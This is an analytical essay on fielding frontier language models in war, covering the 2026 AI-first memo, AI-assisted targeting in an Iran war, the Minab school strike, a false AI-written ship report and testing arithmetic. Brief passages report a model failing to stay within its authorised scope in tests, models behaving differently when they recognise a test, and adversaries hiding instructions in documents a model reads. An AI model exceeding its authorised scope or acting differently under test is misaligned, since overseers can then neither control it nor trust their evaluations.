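A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. The same model can summarise intelligence reports, translate an intercepted message, draft an order or answer a planner's question about fuel. American headquarters often use these models through Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that brings together satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other data. Operators can ask questions about this data in ordinary language, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

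Language models are harder to test than a fuze, which has one job and can be assessed in one series of trials. A language model can be used for thousands of tasks, and one that summarises reports well may still misread a ship's manifest. Its answers can change with the wording of a question, and its output is usually partly random, so two officers who ask the same question may get different answers. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may have different faults from the old one.

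A language model's false statements also read as smoothly as its true ones, so readers won't notice them unless they check the original evidence. A wrong Enigma key, by contrast, produced gibberish, which made the error obvious.

Armed forces can still test a model one task at a time. Suppose a headquarters will accept one serious error in 500 intelligence summaries. By the rule of three, its analysts would have to check 1,500 summaries and find no serious errors. At half an hour each, that would take 750 hours, or about a month for five people. Armed forces can easily do this for one task, but they would have to repeat it for every important task and every new model.

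### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum, issued by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, treats military AI as a race that the fastest side will win. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he didn't define alignment or estimate either risk. AI developers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set, and commentators have generally assumed that he meant the same.

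Hegseth told the department's AI office to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The five analysts in the example would finish checking one task about when the model was due in every headquarters.

He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. The memorandum does not itself waive any tests, but a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board could therefore waive testing rules that exist only as department policy, though not the laws on operational testing.

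Merle Tuve, who ran the proximity fuze programme, would have approved of parts of the strategy. Hegseth wanted operators to try new systems, report back within days and get quick corrections. A critic in Inkstick objects that he measures success by how fast the forces adopt technology rather than how well it works. This is slightly unfair, because he also asked for measures of "mission impact" in the memorandum. But he didn't ask for a count of errors, and without one nobody can tell whether a system is becoming more reliable.

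Adoption has been fast. GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial models, had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to The Decoder. The June figure probably counts everyone who had ever used the site, since TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that about 1.3 million people had tried it in its first five months. The Navy has copied Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment into its own AI strategy.

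### Claude and Maven in Iran

Two people told the Washington Post that, before the war, Maven and Claude together produced hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates and a ranking by importance (News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). One source said the system had turned weeks of planning into something close to real time. The Pentagon also used Maven to help choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that people always made the final decision on what to strike.

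*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* gives more than 2,000 American targets in the first six days. These figures imply about 330 targets a day in the first six days and about 460 a day for the rest of the month, but they are hard to compare because NDTV's figure covers only American strikes. The Post's sources said the software suggested hundreds of targets for the first day, while The Decoder gives about 1,000. None of these reports gives the number of suggested targets that planners rejected, which would at least indicate how closely people were checking them.

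These numbers don't measure accuracy. If planners had misidentified 1% of the 13,000 targets, 130 strikes would have been mistaken. To show that the error rate was below 1%, investigators would have to check about 300 of the struck targets at random and find no mistakes, and nobody has published such a check.

Maven also analyses the results of strikes. This can show whether a building is still standing, but it may not show whether the building was a proper target. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, a photograph of the destroyed school will look like evidence of a successful strike.

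The only published accuracy figures are older and are for a simpler task. According to Pentagon data reported in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are for image recognition software, so they can't be used to judge Claude.

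By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. The Air Force had made a similar mistake in Laos, where it measured success by counting trucks.

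### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, and other counts exceed 170. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, so there is no official public finding on what part AI played.

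The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg. The building had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that it later had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the building as military seven years later.

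Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. If each of these five groups independently caught 80% of such errors, about one error in 3,000 would get past all of them. But if they all rely on the same database entry, the later reviews add little to the first, and as many as one error in five may get through. At Minab, all the reviewers seem to have been confident in the old classification.

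According to Bloomberg's sources, some of the staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This looks like automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, these staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir had not agreed to provide.

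CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them to save time. These warnings may have come from a different part of the software. If the planners saw them, the main failure at Minab was one of command.

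Officials told The New York Times that the strike was a human error regardless of how the target was selected, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reaches the same conclusion. They are probably right about the origin of the mistake, which was in the database long before Claude. But software had let planners prepare over a thousand targets in days. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the time needed for some of the work on proposed target lists fell from hours to minutes. With a slower process, the military would have attacked fewer places on the first day, and planners would have had more time to look at a recent photograph of each.

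The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have checked the school. Central Command, which ran the war, had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. At ten minutes per target, reviewing a thousand targets would have taken one person 167 hours, or ten people about 17 hours each.

Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with the tool says it has already found anomalies. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. People also made targeting mistakes without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

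### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report written with the help of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

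The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the findings into an intelligence report in the standard format. The report went out across the military, and its readers treated it like any other. The format may well have made the claim more convincing, since readers would normally assume that a trained person had weighed the evidence behind it.

Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and realised that the cargo was something else. They called off the boarding.

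One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The second claim is harder to accept, because China might only have protested a boarding. In 1993, by most accounts, the United States insisted that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none, which shows that American intelligence could be wrong about a Chinese cargo without a chatbot's involvement. The two countries did not fight then, but in 2026 the United States was already at war in the region, and armed men boarding a ship can be drawn into a fight that neither government wants.

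All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so it is not known whether a frontier model made the mistake. It is also unclear who should have noticed it first. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says in its summary that the analyst misidentified the cargo, while other outlets blame the chatbot. The two versions may describe the same event, since an analyst who passes on a chatbot's answer without checking it has made the same mistake.

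Claims like this need extra checking because what they describe is so rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot always recognises them but also wrongly reports them on one innocent ship in 1,000. It would then produce about ten false reports for every true one. An analyst who had seen the chatbot read hundreds of ordinary manifests correctly might reasonably trust it, but would usually be wrong to believe it when it reported nuclear parts.

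The officials caught the error by going back to the evidence, just as Bletchley's clerks tested a key on the rest of a message. By then the aircraft were already flying, and apparently nothing had required an earlier check. According to officials who spoke to CNN, the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces. A label on the report saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have been easy to add and might have prompted the same check before anyone planned a boarding.

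### Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's shelved model

In his strategy, Hegseth also told the department to use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military use. He wanted the words "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic would not agree to this for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval.

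By most accounts, Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to control such weapons, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could reveal by combining scattered data about citizens. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use AI for either purpose, and that the government, not a private supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a product within the law.

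An operational test could examine Anthropic's claim that the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but neither side has published one. The Pentagon's argument is about who has the right to decide, so it doesn't depend on how reliable the models are.

Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The US military kept using Claude in the war because it had no replacement ready. One person told the Post that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the government could use its legal powers to maintain it. By most accounts, the Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued the government. In November, International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reported that Iran was demanding accountability for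 the use of Claude and Maven against it.

Replacing Claude in Maven with a different model would create a new combination of model and system, much as the change of powder did with the M16. Planners who had learned over months where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn the new model's errors from scratch. Hegseth had asked for systems whose parts could be replaced quickly, but a model that is easy to install may still be unreliable.

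More direct evidence about alignment comes from OpenAI. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In a military headquarters, a model with this fault might send messages nobody requested or search files its user was not allowed to see.

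The tests worked as intended, exposing the fault before the public or the armed forces had the model. But they also showed that one of its makers' most advanced models still did not reliably stay within its limits. A military that takes each new model within 30 days of release has little time to repeat such tests, so it depends heavily on suppliers' willingness to hold back a product their customers want.

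### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026 GAO, the congressional audit agency, published a review of how the Pentagon was applying its principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the main survey answers.

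| Answer | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding | 3 |

The first answer is less worrying than it looks, since any serious team should find risks in a new system. The third is the most serious, because a fault that appears only in use can last for years if nobody looks for it. But some projects were at an early stage, when an official might not yet know about later monitoring.

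GAO didn't select the ten projects at random, so the ten can't provide a reliable rate for all 300. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be compatible with a true share between 7% and 65%. KJZZ also didn't report which of the projects, if any, used frontier models.

The findings about staff are firmer. The department's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts said working together could have eased problems they had during that time.

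The same division leads the department's red teaming of frontier AI, in which testers try to make a model fail, according to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief. Three people were not doing all of this work, since other offices and the suppliers also run tests, but they would have been too few even for the month-long check of one task described earlier.

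The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to staff the division properly and give the council a charter. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's argument that this work would help the department field AI faster. The proximity fuze, which was test-fired daily, supports that view.

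### Chinese military AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want many of the same things from AI, but outsiders know much less about what they have fielded. For years, Chinese leaders have described "intelligentised" warfare, with AI in everything from logistics to command, as a goal. Most of the public evidence consists of research papers, patents and purchase notices, which show what a laboratory claims to have built or a unit hoped to buy, but rarely whether anyone used it in operations.

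In 2024, by most accounts, researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had adapted it from Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta said its terms did not allow military use, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released powerful models in the same way in early 2025, and PLA units and their suppliers reportedly began adopting them within months. Military hospitals used them to help plan treatment, and the state arms manufacturer Norinco advertised a DeepSeek-powered vehicle to support troops in combat. Because the PLA can run such models on its own computers, a supplier cannot withdraw them during a war, as American officials feared Anthropic might.

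Chinese claims about performance deserve the same suspicion as American strike counts. In 2025, according to press reports, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a planning system built on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds for each scenario, which seems too short for much assessment. The figures also don't show whether the system's assessments were any good.

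Chinese officers and engineers have raised serious doubts in their own journals about the reliability of military AI. Western researchers who have read dozens of these articles report that the Chinese writers worry that AI systems are hard to explain, easy for an enemy to deceive and likely to fail in conditions unlike those of their training. The Chinese writers also complain about a lack of good military data. China has not fought a major war since 1979, whereas Hegseth, in his memorandum, describes two decades of American combat data as a great advantage. Much of that data comes from fighting insurgents, so it may be less useful for a war at sea.

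Commentators in the PLA's newspaper have argued that AI should assist commanders and must not replace them. Their reasons may be political as well as technical, since the Communist Party insists on firm control of the army. Published doubts are weak evidence of caution in practice. American officers publish similar doubts, and researchers everywhere have a reason to emphasise problems they want funding to solve.

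Journalists and congressional auditors revealed most of the American failures. China has no free press or independent auditor to do the same for the PLA, so Chinese analysts may have misread just as many manifests without outsiders learning of it. Chinese commanders may not know either, if their subordinates are afraid to report that a system the leadership has praised does not work.

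## Whether early fielding of frontier AI would pay in a US–China war

In a war with China, the United States would probably gain from fielding frontier AI models early for supply planning and most cyber defence, where people can usually find mistakes within days and undo them. The case is much weaker for choosing targets and for autonomous weapons, where mistakes can kill people before anyone notices and might widen the war. These judgements depend on how long the war lasts and how quickly users find faults, and nobody can predict either with much confidence.

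### How long a war over Taiwan might last

Most estimates start with a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian and Heginbotham) describes a wargame of such an invasion, run 24 times by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. Most games lasted six to eight turns of three to four days each, or about 18 to 32 days of fighting, according to Breaking Defense (2022).

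A real war could easily continue past the point where the game stopped. In Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*, Mark Cancian, who helped design the game, says that ground fighting takes weeks or months to produce anything meaningful. He cites the 1945 battle of Okinawa, which lasted nearly three months. In a later CSIS game about a Chinese blockade, play moved in one-week steps and the players chose how far to escalate. Some teams escalated to a high level of violence and others found a way to limit it, according to CSIS's *Report Launch*.

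Other studies consider much longer wars. Arostegui (2026), in *Protracted War against the PRC*, a collection of papers from a US Army War College conference, warns that expecting a short, limited war "may be optimistic" and that a large, long one is at least as likely. One paper describes a hypothetical Chinese plan that starts with seizing Taiwan and continues with operations against Alaska and Hawaii. Taipei Times (2025) describes a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which China blockades and invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and both sides suffer catastrophic losses but neither can win.

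RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* explores whether wars could last longer than planners usually assume, so its scenarios show that a long war is plausible but not how likely it is. The same is true of papers from a conference on long wars. Planners should probably allow for a war lasting anywhere from a few weeks to several years.

The fighting might also come in bursts. CNAS (2023), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how forces can use up the weapons they need for large offensives and then need time to rebuild. Engineers could use such a lull to test and repair AI tools, if they had kept good records of what the tools did in the first weeks.

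### The case for speed

If China could take Taiwan in a few weeks, a tool still in testing would be useless. Lee (2024) explains that American strategy aims to blunt an invasion before China can achieve a fait accompli. If that failed, the United States would have to accept Chinese control of Taiwan or fight a long war to take the island back.

*Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) puts the distance across the Taiwan Strait at roughly 100 miles, which a fleet sailing at 15 knots could cross in about six hours. In that time the defenders would have to identify hundreds or perhaps thousands of targets, choose a weapon for each, and fire from ships, aircraft and ground batteries. Kuntz thinks an AI network, possibly with permission to fire on its own, might be the only way to do this fast enough. She found no public sign that anyone had built a network on that scale.

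Combat also reveals things that tests can't. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, points out in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) that military testing cannot really replicate what an enemy will do. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* describes two software engineers who supported an army unit during a real war (presumably the one in Ukraine, since the story dates from July 2022). They built a program to find camouflaged targets and improved it with the soldiers who used it. Contractors worked in much the same way in the 1991 Gulf War, repairing new equipment beside its users.

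China might also move first. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of humans. A country with such a model could fix weaknesses in its own software before an enemy found them, or search the enemy's software for weaknesses to attack.

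The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate among Harvard students in early 2026. The team defending the American strategy argued that falling behind was the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. Similar reasoning underlies Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and Watson-Watt's defence of his third-best radar.

Testing can be too slow for frontier AI, since a six-month test might approve a model that its maker had already replaced. Reusing the same questions on the new model would save the testers a lot of time, but they would still have to check its answers.

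### Why superiority is not security

Danzig made a detailed case for caution in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), arguing that military superiority is not the same as security. A stronger force may deter attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. He expected complex, opaque and interconnected technologies to cause accidents and unforeseen effects and to give enemies chances for sabotage. Rivals usually copy new technologies quickly and may take less care over safety, so an American lead can increase the dangers Americans face.

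He also thought that keeping a "human in the loop" gave little protection. Modern commanders see most of a battle on screens. If a computer has collected, sorted and interpreted all the information, the person approving a strike has no independent way to judge it, which was the problem the Patriot crews had in 2003.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes a Cold War advantage that didn't last. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, and officials assumed their lead would last a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same, with larger missiles that carried more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, so both had a reason to strike first in a crisis. Scharre (2026) doubts that the United States will get even such a temporary lead in military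 AI, because the technology spreads easily.

One argument for early fielding is that China will field AI whatever the United States does. American caution would not prevent Chinese accidents, and it might leave American forces weaker when one happened. Danzig seems to accept much of this argument. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he urged the Pentagon to "get out of bed" and said that moving first in cyber operations gives a "significant but perishable" advantage. He recalled officers in the 1990s who didn't want to vaccinate troops against anthrax until there was a vaccine against every biological threat.

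Danzig's two positions are largely compatible. In 2018 he wanted engineers to design in safeguards from the start and commanders to plan for failures, which can be done without much delay. In 2025 his main example was repairing one's own software before an enemy attacks it, which is mostly protective. But he also wanted to plant hidden weaknesses in opponents' systems as a deterrent, which could cause the kind of accident he had warned about.

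The United States also has few people to do the testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. They argue that better testing would speed up adoption, because soldiers learn to avoid tools they don't trust. This is a good argument for testing in peacetime, but it doesn't settle what to do with an untested tool once a war has started.

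A force that prepares only for the first month may also do badly later. Montgomery and Ouellet (2024), in *American Defense Planning in the Shadow of Protracted War*, warn that the cost of preparing for a short war could handicap the United States in a long one. For AI, a balanced plan would include spare computers to replace those the enemy destroys and staff to collect error reports.

### A calculation of fielding now or waiting

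An invented example shows how much the answer depends on detection time. Suppose a war lasts 12 months. A new AI tool produces 10 units of military benefit a month if it is sound and costs 20 a month if it is faulty, until its users discover the fault and withdraw it. The tool has a 60% chance of being sound if the force fields it now, and 90% if the force tests and corrects it for six months first. If it takes d months to discover a fault, the expected results are

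fielding now: 0.6 × 120 − 0.4 × 20d = 72 − 8d,

waiting: 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 20d = 54 − 2d.

The formula for waiting holds for d up to six months, since by then the war is over.

| Detection time | Fielding now | Waiting six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 | 52 |
| 2 months | 56 | 50 |
| 3 months | 48 | 48 |
| 6 months | 24 | 42 |
| Never detected | −24 | 42 |

The two choices are equal at three months. The US Navy needed eight months of war to confirm that its torpedoes ran too deep. On these numbers, it should have waited or, better, tested the torpedoes properly before the war.

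A short war favours early fielding less than one might expect, because it leaves users little time to discover that a tool is doing harm. Advocates of speed are right that a tool still in testing can't help in a one-month war. An untested tool would produce an average of 6 units in that month, minus the harm from any fault. If nobody discovers a fault before the war ends, that harm averages 8 units, and the force would have done better without the tool. Users would have to find a fault within about three weeks for early fielding to come out ahead.

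The example also assumes that the force never repairs a faulty tool. If users take one month to find the fault and engineers can fix it one month later, the 12-month result rises from 64 to 104 for fielding now, but only from 52 to 56 for waiting. This difference is the best numerical argument for learning in combat, but it depends on engineers understanding the fault and not creating a new one when they repair it.

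Now add a small chance of a loss that nobody can reverse, such as escalation to nuclear war. Suppose a faulty tool has a 1% chance of causing one in each month of use. With a detection time of one month, and no repairs, the total chance is 0.4 × 1% = 0.4% if the force fields the tool now and 0.1% if it waits. Fielding now is ahead by 12 units, so waiting becomes the better choice if the loss is worse than

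12 / 0.003 = 4,000 units,

or about 33 times what a sound tool would produce in the whole war. A nuclear exchange would surely be worse than that. For a tool that orders spare tyres, however, the chance of causing one is practically zero, so the original comparison still holds.

Defeat can be irreversible too, and a useful tool would make it less likely. If early fielding cut the chance of losing the war by one percentage point, that might justify a 0.3-point rise in the chance of an equally bad accident. The same rise in the chance of nuclear war would be much harder to justify, because nuclear war would be far worse than losing Taiwan.

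The force could also give the tool to a tenth of its users for the first month and then to everyone if no fault appeared. If those users found faults as quickly as the whole force would, the expected result would be about 66 units, slightly better than fielding it everywhere at once, and the chance of an irreversible loss would fall to 0.04%. A smaller group might take longer to find faults, but checking more of each user's results could partly make up for that.

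### What is new about frontier models

Copies of a mass-produced weapon have always shared faults. Every Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep, but this did not affect the Navy's radar or supply lists. The same frontier model might plan supplies, write software and suggest targets, so one weakness could affect all three tasks.

Suppose 100 headquarters each have a 5% chance of making a serious misjudgement on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about five will be wrong on an average day, and the chance of 20 or more being wrong on the same day is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, the average is still five, but each day there is a 5% chance that all 100 will be wrong. An army can usually cope with five bad decisions, but a hundred on the same day could lose a campaign. Using models from several suppliers would help, though less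 than one might hope, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

Using the same model at many headquarters can make its faults easier to find. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses, one headquarters that uses the model ten times a day will see it about once every 100 days, while a hundred such headquarters will see it about once a day between them. The wider use helps only if someone recognises the fault and collects the reports in one place.

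Repairs can also be much faster than in the past. In 1991 the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach the last batteries, whereas a supplier can now send a new model over a network within hours. But engineers usually can't fix a language model by correcting one line. They have to train it further or change its instructions, which may alter its answers to unrelated questions that testers have already checked. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting a system approved for the department's networks in under six months. Commanders would presumably waive some of the approval requirements in wartime.

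Fast repair depends on communications, which both sides would attack. Frontier models normally run in large data centres, so a ship that loses its satellite link also loses access to the model. It could carry a smaller model, but that would be a different system with its own faults. Without the link, engineers could not receive the ship's error reports or send it repairs. In the example, waiting would become the better choice if detection time rose from one month to four.

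China might also steal an American model. The Germans in 1943 had to wait for a bomber to crash before they could examine its radar, but China could test thousands of deceptions on a stolen model in private and use only those that worked. Even without a copy, it could hide instructions in documents the model is likely to read. Danzig advised planners to assume that rivals will steal or copy new technology. One question on a checklist he reproduced from an American intelligence research agency is whether the government would regret having developed the technology if that happened.

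Misalignment could make tests less reliable. AI developers have reported that some models can recognise a test and act differently during it, which a fuze cannot do. If a model did this, even 1,500 perfect trials would be little evidence of how it would behave in a war. Testing can still expose this kind of fault, as OpenAI's tests of its shelved model did. There is no public evidence that misalignment has caused harm in a military operation, and any estimate of the risk is mostly guesswork.

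### Which tasks suit early fielding

Armed forces can judge each use of a model by asking whether people can check its output, whether its failures are independent of one another, whether users can report faults, and whether an enemy can exploit it.

| Task | Can people check it? | Are failures independent? | Can users report faults? | Can the enemy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planning | Usually, within days | Partly | Yes | With difficulty |
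| Code and cyber defence | Partly, before use | Rarely | Yes, while networks work | Yes |
| Intelligence summaries | Yes, against the sources | Partly | If they notice them | Yes |
| Suggesting targets | Slowly | Rarely | Seldom | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Seldom before an attack | Rarely | Often not | Yes |

Supply planning is the easiest case. If a model predicts that a squadron will need 40 tyres and it uses 90, the supply officer will find out within days. The US Air Force already uses AI to predict failures in thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. A false alarm about a pump wastes an hour or two of a mechanic's time. A missed failure is more serious, so the Air Force should also keep its ordinary inspection schedule. The worst likely error is that every base orders too few of the same part and has to wait weeks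 for a ship to cross the Pacific.

Fielding AI early for cyber defence is more dangerous, but waiting also does more harm. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026) warns that without AI defences, critical systems would face automated attacks on a scale that people could not handle. It predicts that attackers will have the advantage at first. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) stresses that organisations also need better software and stronger ordinary security. These measures don't depend on an immature technology, so armed forces could adopt them immediately.

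Programmers can catch most AI-written code that doesn't work by testing it on a copy of the system first, but code that works can still contain a weakness that lets an attacker in. A bad fix can also spread quickly. In July 2024, by most accounts, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, though no AI model was involved. Installing each fix on a small share of machines first would prevent most failures of this kind.

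AI-written intelligence summaries are tempting because commanders planning a campaign must absorb a great deal of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions based on it. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) describe this pressure and argue that enthusiasm for AI tools should be balanced by an understanding of their limits. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Summarising a document is usually easier than answering from memory, so these rates don't apply directly to summaries, but they are a good reason to measure the error rate on real reports.

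Analysts can check a false statement in a summary by opening the source, if the model has cited one. Nobody can spot an omission without reading all the original reports. Analysts could measure how often a model leaves out important reports by adding some they already know to be important and checking whether the summary mentions them. Headquarters could reasonably use models early as a reading aid, as long as nobody launches an operation until a person has read the underlying evidence. That rule would have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

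Mistaken targets are harder to catch, and a model's confidence may not help identify them. *On Optimism* describes a test of a Pentagon algorithm that had learned to find missiles from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

Human approval is a weak check when reviewers have to hurry. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that an Israeli system marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each. Officers estimated that 10% of them, or about 3,700 people, were marked by mistake. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Users also seldom learn about such mistakes, because the people who know that a target was wrong have usually been killed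 or are on the enemy's side.

The argument for early use is stronger for a narrow class of targets, such as large ships heading for Taiwan during an invasion. A large ship at sea is easier to identify than a building in a city, and a second sensor can confirm its position and course. Mistakes would still happen, especially since China would probably use civilian ferries to carry troops. But the defenders might have only six hours, and the alternative could be to let most of the fleet through. Planners generally have time to take another look at buildings, which don't move.

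Autonomous weapons do worst on all four questions. *On Optimism* reports that US marines once defeated a system meant to recognise people approaching a position. Some hid under cardboard boxes, one carried a small tree, and others somersaulted for more than 1,000 feet. An enemy would be at least as inventive. Forces most want weapons to act alone when communications have failed, but that is also when users are least able to report a fault or recall the weapon.

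Some automatic weapons work well. Israel's Iron Dome, which can launch interceptors on its own, has reportedly stopped about 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers. Its task is narrow, and its crews soon find out whether a missile has landed. But Kuntz notes that enough missiles at once would overwhelm it. A force that badly needed a new autonomous weapon could make it safer by limiting it to a small area of sea and programming it to switch off after a few hours.

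### Escalation between nuclear powers

None of the older cases involved using an immature technology in a direct war between two nuclear-armed countries. The CSIS invasion game excluded nuclear weapons, so it can't show how likely their use would be. RAND researchers found only a narrow range of scenarios in which great powers could fight a long war without using nuclear weapons, according to OODA Loop's summary, *RAND Researchers Explore Scenarios for a U.S. Victory in a War*.

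An AI system could contribute to escalation without controlling nuclear weapons. By most accounts, some Chinese missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Suppose a model marks a launcher as conventional, and an American strike destroys it along with nuclear warheads stored nearby. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them and decide to use their remaining nuclear weapons before losing them. If a shared model repeated the mistake at several bases, the strikes would look even more like a deliberate campaign.

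Speed adds to the danger. Danzig compared modern military networks with the mobilisation plans of 1914, which put pressure on governments to strike before the other side was ready. The German plans were so complicated that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without also attacking France, his generals told him it was impossible. Cyber weapons create similar pressure to strike early, because a weapon that exploits a particular flaw becomes useless once the enemy fixes the flaw.

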